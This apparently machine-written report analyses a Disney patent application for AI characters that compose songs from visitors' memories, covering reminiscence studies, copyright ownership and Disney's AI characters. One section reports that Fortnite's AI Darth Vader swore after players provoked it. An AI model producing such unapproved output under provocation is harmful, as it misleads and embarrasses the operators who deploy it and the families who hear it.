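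We can learn little from these figures about a song made for one person. An uploaded track competes with millions of others for strangers' attention, but Ana's song about Leo only has to please her and perhaps a few cousins, and she may never upload it. Her family could play it every winter even if strangers would skip it after ten seconds. To find out whether people value such songs, researchers would have to ask those whose memories went into them.

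### Studies that start from personal memories

Research on AI and memories has mostly involved older people, and very little of it tests songs. The focus on older people comes from their care, which often includes *reminiscence therapy*, in which people talk about their past with the help of photos, music or familiar objects.

The closest match to Disney's idea is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Enhancing Collaborative Storytelling for People with Dementia through AI-Based Media Generation* (Burghelea, 2025). Burghelea built software for a social robot that helps a person with dementia and a companion write a story together. A language model turns the story into descriptions of a picture and a song. An image generator makes the picture automatically, but a caregiver has to paste the song description into a service such as Suno and save the result for the robot to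 play.

Burghelea left the song step manual to protect privacy. The software bases the song description on the story's emotional tone, style and instruments, so the music company could receive the mood without the story. Disney's mood modifier could protect privacy in the same way. Moss could send an outside service the word "proud" and the tale of Aunt Fern, but nothing about Leo. Burghelea's software gives pictures less protection, since it sends their descriptions to an outside server.

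Burghelea tested the software on four invented stories, including one about a pet's birthday, and no one with dementia took part. The pictures mostly fitted the stories, though about one in four had a mistake such as an extra character. Each picture took 56 seconds on average, a long wait in a conversation. The software handled concrete feedback well, such as a request for more birds, but responded less clearly to "make it feel more peaceful". These results cover only the pictures, so they don't show whether the songs suited the stories or whether anyone would have enjoyed them.

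An older study involved real users, but no songs. *Promoting Personalized Reminiscence Among Cognitively Intact Older Adults* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GoodTimes, a photo album app that talks with users about their pictures. The app stores people, places and stories in a knowledge graph, much like the one in Disney's claims. Of the thirteen people aged 58 to 84 who tried it in early 2023, twelve reported a positive experience, eleven said it made them happy, and four thought they would need technical help to use it. With so few people, the true share of users with a positive experience could plausibly be as low as 64%. The study also had no comparison group, so the pleasure may have come from the photos, which an ordinary album would have provided.

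MIT Media Lab's *Personalized Animated Movies* describes short animations that software adapted to each person's reports of their own mood and behaviour. Participants had strong emotional reactions and wrote longer reflections than they did with animations that weren't personalised. This is the most direct evidence that personal material makes a difference, but MIT's brief account omits the number of participants, and the project used films about moods and habits rather than songs about favourite memories.

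Burghelea also cites research in which music improved mood and reduced agitation in people with dementia. That music was familiar or already meant something to the listener, so the findings may not apply to AI songs, which are new to the listener. A new song might work if its story is familiar, but Moss's songs are about an otter's childhood rather than the listener's.

### What Disney's character would add

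A general song generator can already do the part of Disney's system that looked hardest in 2023. Disney could have its software write Moss's lyrics and send them to Lyria with a request for a proud, bouncy tune. The song application would add a question asked in conversation, a character with its own past, and a performance.

The question may be the most valuable of the three. A song generator starts with an empty text box, and many people would type "a song about my grandad". Google tells developers that vague requests produce generic results. Moss could ask where the pond was, or what Leo shouted when Ana fell over. But an ordinary chatbot could ask the same questions and then write the request, so this advantage doesn't depend on having a character like Moss.

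The character's past is harder to copy, and its value is less certain. A song about the character's Aunt Fern would charm some people, but others would wonder why it wasn't about their own grandfather. Leite and colleagues' work with PIPER suggests that children may like a robot with opinions of its own, but it didn't test a robot that sings.

Current generators are least suited to live performance. Lyria delivers a finished recording, so Moss would have to keep Ana talking until the song was ready. Moss would also need the same singing voice every day, which is difficult with a model whose results vary. The variation would help when two children's stories matched the same swimming lesson, because they would hear different tunes. Lyria also returns timed lyrics, which could help animators match Moss's mouth to the words.

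No study described here isolates any of these effects on a song made from a memory. An experiment could do so by giving each participant a song under one of eight conditions, which would combine a conversation or a written form, a character with or without a past, and a live performance or a recording. With 128 people, half of them assigned to each feature, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect from any one feature. They should also include a group who tell their memory but get no song, because most of the pleasure may come from telling it.

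### Who would own Ana's song

Ana probably wouldn't own the song, and in the United States most of it might belong to nobody. US copyright protects only what a human author creates. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that a written request to a generator doesn't normally make the user an author, because the user supplies ideas and the generator determines how they are expressed. Trying many versions of the request doesn't change this. People can still own any writing, art or music of theirs that remains recognisable in the result, as well as creative changes they make afterwards.

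Telling Moss a memory is even further from authorship than writing a request. Ana may not know what kind of song she will get, and she doesn't choose its words or tune. The events she describes are facts, which copyright doesn't protect. If Moss sang "Leo let go, and you slid across the ice", the machine would have generated that wording from her story.

Ana would have a better case if Moss used her own words. Copyright can protect a spoken story once someone records it with the speaker's permission, if it is original enough. A long, vivid account of learning to skate might qualify, though a plain sentence about it might not. If the lyrics repeated a good part of that account, Ana could own that part, but not the melody or the singing.

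The surest way for Ana to own part of the song is to write the lyrics herself and have Lyria set them to music. In a similar case, an artist fed a drawing into an image generator, and the Copyright Office registered what was still visible of the drawing but not what the machine had added.

Disney could have a stronger claim than Ana to parts of Moss's song. If human writers created Moss and the story of Aunt Fern, Disney would own their work, and enough of it might remain in the lyrics for copyright to apply. The design choice that makes the song less personal to Ana would then also give Disney more control over it. But claim 2 of the song application would let a computer invent the character's memories, and Disney's rights in those would be much weaker.

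Disney could set rules for visitors through a contract, for example by letting families share their songs but not sell them. A contract can't create a copyright in a machine-made melody, so a stranger who heard the tune could probably reuse it, unless the generator had copied it from an existing song that belonged to someone else. Constantin reports that a Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 over works its model had memorised and songs it had produced.

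## 2025 and 2026: the talking characters Disney has built or patented

As of early December 2026, Disney does not appear to have commented publicly on the song application or announced a product that uses it. One of its characters has held AI-generated conversations in a video game, and its researchers have shown robots that answer visitors with recorded lines. Neither is known to turn a visitor's memory into a song.

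| Character or method | Date | Stage | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader in *Fortnite* | 16 May 2025 | Released in a game | A language model writes them |
| Costumed characters that talk | 3 November 2026 | Granted patent | A language model writes them, and a performer sets the tone |
| Training a model to stay in character | 10 November 2026 | Granted patent | A model trained for one character writes them |
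| The Anzellans | 18 November 2026 | Prototype | People write and record them, and AI picks one |

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, began talking with players of the online game *Fortnite* on 16 May 2025. Epic Games, which runs *Fortnite*, built the feature in consultation with Disney and its *Star Wars* studio, Lucasfilm, according to Disney.

Google's AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash generated Vader's dialogue, and a model from the voice company ElevenLabs turned it into speech, according to Fortnite (2025). The voice imitated James Earl Jones, the actor most associated with Vader, who had died the year before. Players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission, according to WDW News Today's *Epic Games Adds Darth Vader Coversational AI Feature to Fortnite* (2025).

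Nobody at Epic or Disney had approved Vader's lines in advance, and the character was soon swearing during games. Epic quickly patched the problem, according to Cosmic Book News' *AI Darth Vader in Fortnite Sparks Labor Complaint from SAG-AFTRA*. A patch can block particular words, but blocking every remark that would embarrass Disney is much harder, especially when millions of players can try to provoke one.

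Despite the episode, Epic introduced Conversations in April 2026, an experimental feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

A song would be easier to check than Vader's conversation. A reply has to come almost at once, but a visitor might not mind waiting 20 seconds for a song, which is long enough for software to check all the lyrics and reject them if necessary. If a bad lyric did get through, though, the character would sing it to a family who would probably be filming.

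On 19 May, three days after Vader's debut, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. It filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. Newsday reported that the union alleged the company had used AI voices to replace union members' work without giving notice or bargaining.

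Jones's consent wasn't in dispute. Before he died, he had signed a deal that let the voice company Respeecher use his archived recordings, and his family supported the *Fortnite* feature. In its statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the use of new technology to share such performances with new generations, but it was concerned for the living actors who had previously imitated Vader in video games. The law firm Proskauer likewise describes the dispute as about the process, not the technology.

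A singing character would raise the same issue. Unlike an actor who records 200 lines, an actor who licenses a voice to a song generator doesn't know what the character will perform. The actor also doesn't know how much paid work the generator will replace.

### The Anzellans

Eighteen months after Vader's debut, Disney introduced talking robots that can say only what someone has recorded for them. *Meet the Anzellans* (Moss, 2026) describes three small *Star Wars* aliens named Vilo Vele, Kado Bre'a and Jibu Bre'a. (This Moss is a Disney writer, not the toy otter.) Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the company's theme parks, built them with Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services. Disney calls them an Audio-Animatronics prototype.

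Each figure has hidden cameras and microphones, which send what they pick up to AWS servers, according to TechSpot's *Disney's new Star Wars robots use AI to react to guests* (2026). A small, fast AI model handles immediate reactions, such as making eye contact with someone who has just walked up. Larger, slower models process the wider context and plan longer exchanges. The system then chooses a recorded line and plays it with an animation.

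Suppose a boy walks up and says, "My sister taught me to ride a bike." The fast model could turn all three heads towards him while a larger model searches the recordings for a suitable answer. He would hear a line about learning from a sister if the writers had prepared one; otherwise he might get something vaguer, such as "we have something special for you", a line from Disney's own example. The fast model matters because even a one-second delay can spoil the illusion, as TechSpot points out.

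Disney's characters choose what to say from a set of available lines, although its announcement says they "decide for themselves what to say and how to move". Disney is less clear about movement. TechSpot reports that the AI never generates new motion, while *Meet the Anzellans* refers to "dynamic animations" without explaining what makes them dynamic. The software might play complete gestures or blend pieces of them as it runs.

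The figures have no hidden operator, unlike some of Disney's other recent robots. A handler uses a Steam Deck, a handheld games console, to control Disney's Olaf robot, based on the snowman from *Frozen*.

Disney has stressed that people write the lines, and press coverage has repeated this. *‘Our most advanced Audio-Animatronics in the world’* (Krol, 2026) has the summary line: "They can see, listen, and react — but AI isn't writing the script." Disney has good commercial reasons to emphasize this. A recorded Anzellan can't insult a child, invent a fact about an unreleased film, or start talking about the news. In Disney's words, the characters "surprise the guest, without surprising its creators or artists". The approach also lets Disney use AI while telling its fans and the unions that people still do the creative work.

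The Anzellan robots appeared at re:Invent, AWS's conference in Las Vegas, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Vegvari (2026) gives a favourable first-hand account in *I Saw Disney’s AI-Powered Star Wars Animatronics in Action at AWS re:Invent*, and particularly welcomes the control that Disney's designers keep. Vegvari preferred the two walking BDX droids on show nearby, one of which jumped on command. The companies that built the robots were demonstrating them to technology professionals, so the event is weak evidence of how they would cope with a queue of excited children. Disney hasn't committed to putting the Anzellans in a park.

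### Could a scripted character sing about a memory?

An Anzellan could probably do a version of what the song application describes without composing anything. The songs draw on the character's own past, so Disney's writers could write and record them in advance.

Disney could give Moss, the toy otter, 20 memories and record a one-minute song about each in five moods. The 100 songs would total less than two hours of audio, which a company that makes musicals could manage. When Ana described her skating lesson, the software would match it to the song about Moss's swimming lesson, choose the "proud" version and play it. The song could start within a second or two, and a human composer would have written the tune.

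This might even fall within Disney's claims. Claim 1 requires the software to "produce" a composition. That suggests writing a new one, but the patent examiner treated Microsoft's selection of existing lyrics as equivalent to that step, and on that reading, selecting a finished song could also count.

However, the songs would soon repeat. If all 100 were equally likely, there would be about a 50% chance that at least two people in a group of 12 would hear the same song. The real figure would be higher, because many favourite memories are happy and involve family, so some songs would come up much more often than others.

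The recordings also couldn't include anything that only Ana knew, such as Leo's name or the pond. Disney could record a few hundred common first names and insert them into gaps in the songs, as makers of personalised toys have long done, but this would personalise the songs only a little. To sing about the details of Ana's story, the character would need software that writes new words and sings them, much as Vader's software wrote new lines and spoke them.

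Recording the verses about Aunt Fern and having a language model write only two lines about Leo would avoid some of the risk. Software would check those two lines before Moss sang them, but they would still be the part of the song most likely to go wrong.

### Costumed characters that talk

Disney's patents cover characters that are much less scripted than the Anzellans. On 3 November 2026, the US patent office granted "Artificial Intelligence Based Character-Specific Speech Generation", which Disney had filed in May 2024. This is very probably US 12,784,732 B2, since Nebula lists a Disney patent with that number, the same date and a matching subject.

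In the system Young describes, a performer would wear a costume with microphones and sensors that pick up what a guest says and does. A language model would write a reply using this input and a database of the character's personality, favourite words and catchphrases. A second model would turn the reply into speech in the character's voice, played through a hidden speaker, while small motors move the costume's face to match.

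The performer controls the character's mood through a camera inside the costume that reads the performer's face. A smile makes the line sound happy, a smirk smug and a frown disappointed. Because a person judges how the visitor feels, this design avoids one of the song application's biggest difficulties, which is that software can misread a visitor's emotions. If Ana laughed while talking about Leo's death, a performer would probably understand and could soften the character's tone. The performer would need some practice, though, because an accidental grimace could give Mickey Mouse a disappointed tone when he is talking to a child.

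Disney's description includes many optional features, which may not all be in the granted claims. The system could use the weather, the time of day and nearby events, and a human editor could review replies. It could also keep a history of a guest's conversations, without personal details such as age, gender or race. The song application describes a similar history with a similar limit, so a year after filing it, Disney was still working on characters that remember people.

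In this patent, Disney says guests would typically find pre-recorded interactions "lacking spontaneity and immersiveness". Fifteen days after the grant, it unveiled the Anzellans, which speak only in pre-recorded lines. These positions are partly compatible, because AI that chooses lines to suit the situation should make them feel less canned than Disney's simpler uses of recorded speech, such as the Mickey who talked to guests at the Magic Kingdom for five years until 2018. But Disney also had a reason to exaggerate the faults of recorded speech in the patent and play them down in its publicity.

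As with the Anzellans, Disney hasn't announced when, or whether, visitors will meet these characters in its parks.

### Training a model to stay in character

A week later, on 10 November, the patent office granted US 12,792,969 B2, "Machine learning model-based generation of digital personas". Disney had filed it on 30 April 2024, more than a year before Vader swore in *Fortnite*. Claim 1, which Nebula reproduces in full, covers a system that trains a character in stages.

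1. The system trains a model on information about the character's world, so that it can hold a conversation.
2. That model generates some sample conversation, and the system uses it to train the model to avoid "hallucinations" (false statements that a language model makes up), undesirable expressions, or both.
3. The safer model generates more samples. The system trains it on these, along with data about how the character interacts, to give it the character's manner.
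4. The finished model answers a scripted question and receives a quality score. If the score is too low, the system trains it further. If the score is high enough, the system approves the model for conversations with people.

For Moss, the first stage might use stories about the river where the otter grew up. The second could teach the model not to invent a brother for Moss or repeat a visitor's rude word, and the third could teach it to sound cheeky. A scripted question might be "Who taught you to swim?", and a cheeky answer that named Aunt Fern would score well.

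The claim covers only the full set of stages, so a company that trained a character without a scripted test would probably not infringe it. Unlike the song application's claims, this one consists largely of training steps. The patent office granted it, which shows that such a claim could still succeed after the *Recentive* ruling on generic machine learning.

Training makes bad replies rarer but can't rule them out, and rare mistakes are hard to find by testing. If Moss answered 300 scripted questions without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 bad replies a day if it gave 2,000. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one reply in 10,000 was bad, Disney would need about 30,000 test answers without a mistake. The test questions would also have to resemble what visitors ask, including attempts to make Moss swear.

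The patent doesn't cover songwriting, but Disney could use a model trained this way to write Moss's lyrics. There is no sign that Disney used the method for Vader, whose words came from Google's model.

### The "memory bank" report

In September 2026, Disney Food Blog reported that Disney had applied for a patent on animatronics that guests could talk to. The figure would use a "memory bank" and a large language model to answer a guest's question in character. Earlier characters of this kind relied on dialogue trees, in which writers prepare each question and its possible answers.

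This sounds much like the conversation application, in which Fidaleo and colleagues also describe an AI character with a store of its own memories. One of their claims uses a large language model to suggest replies. The persona-training patent is a worse match because its first claim concerns training and includes no memory store for the character to consult.

The link is still only probable. Disney Food Blog gives no title or number for the application, and its summary doesn't mention a step described in the conversation application, matching what the user says to the character's past. A character doesn't need that step if it simply looks up the answer to "Who taught you to swim?"

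The conversation application had been public since April 2024, so a report in September 2026 that treated it as new would most likely concern a continuation. The report could also concern a separate Disney application on a similar idea, or be late coverage of the old one.

### The critics and Disney's defence

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Laughing Place, which published the October report on memory songs. In *Bust?* (2026), published four weeks before that report, the site called on Disney's parks to stop using generative AI. In November, its *Productivity > Product* (2026) called the company's investment in AI a "concerning gamble" that "aims to automate the magic".

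That second article appeared around the time of Disney's Accelerator Day, an event for start-ups that the company supports. Some of the start-ups on show use AI to automate theme park tasks, according to *'Vibe Directing,' Hybrid Filmmaking and Robots* (Cheng, 2026). A few days later, Disney announced a partnership with the software company Adobe on AI tools for concept art, the early drawings that establish how a film or ride will look. *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) contrasts Disney's growing spending on automation with its layoffs and cost-cutting elsewhere.

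The song application is especially open to this kind of criticism. Fans often know who wrote Disney's most loved songs. A machine that produces a new song every two minutes would make songs ordinary, and it would make them from visitors' most treasured memories. A bland song could make both the memory and the character seem less special. The money could instead pay for more live musicians and performers, who can already ask a child about a happy day and make up a silly verse about it.

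Disney's best answer is that AI can provide things that people can't provide for so many visitors. A musician could improvise a song for Ana, but not for each of the thousands of people who pass through a park in a day. Kyle Laughlin, who leads research at Imagineering, said similarly of the Anzellans that the work with AWS could bring characters to life "at the size and scale guests expect". The company also argues that AI can preserve a performance that audiences would otherwise lose. Jones's family said he had always wanted fans of all ages to continue to experience Vader.

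In November 2025, Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors that AI would give users of the streaming service Disney+ "a much more engaged experience", including the ability to create their own content, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. An app that turned memories into songs by Disney characters would fit that plan, though Iger didn't mention one.

People write and perform every line the Anzellans speak, which addresses some of the critics' concerns. The concern about jobs partly remains, because the Anzellans don't need the hidden operator that a robot like Olaf does. A singing Moss would be harder to defend this way if its song were generated. Writers could still invent Aunt Fern and the lake, but Disney could no longer tell its fans that AI wasn't writing the script.
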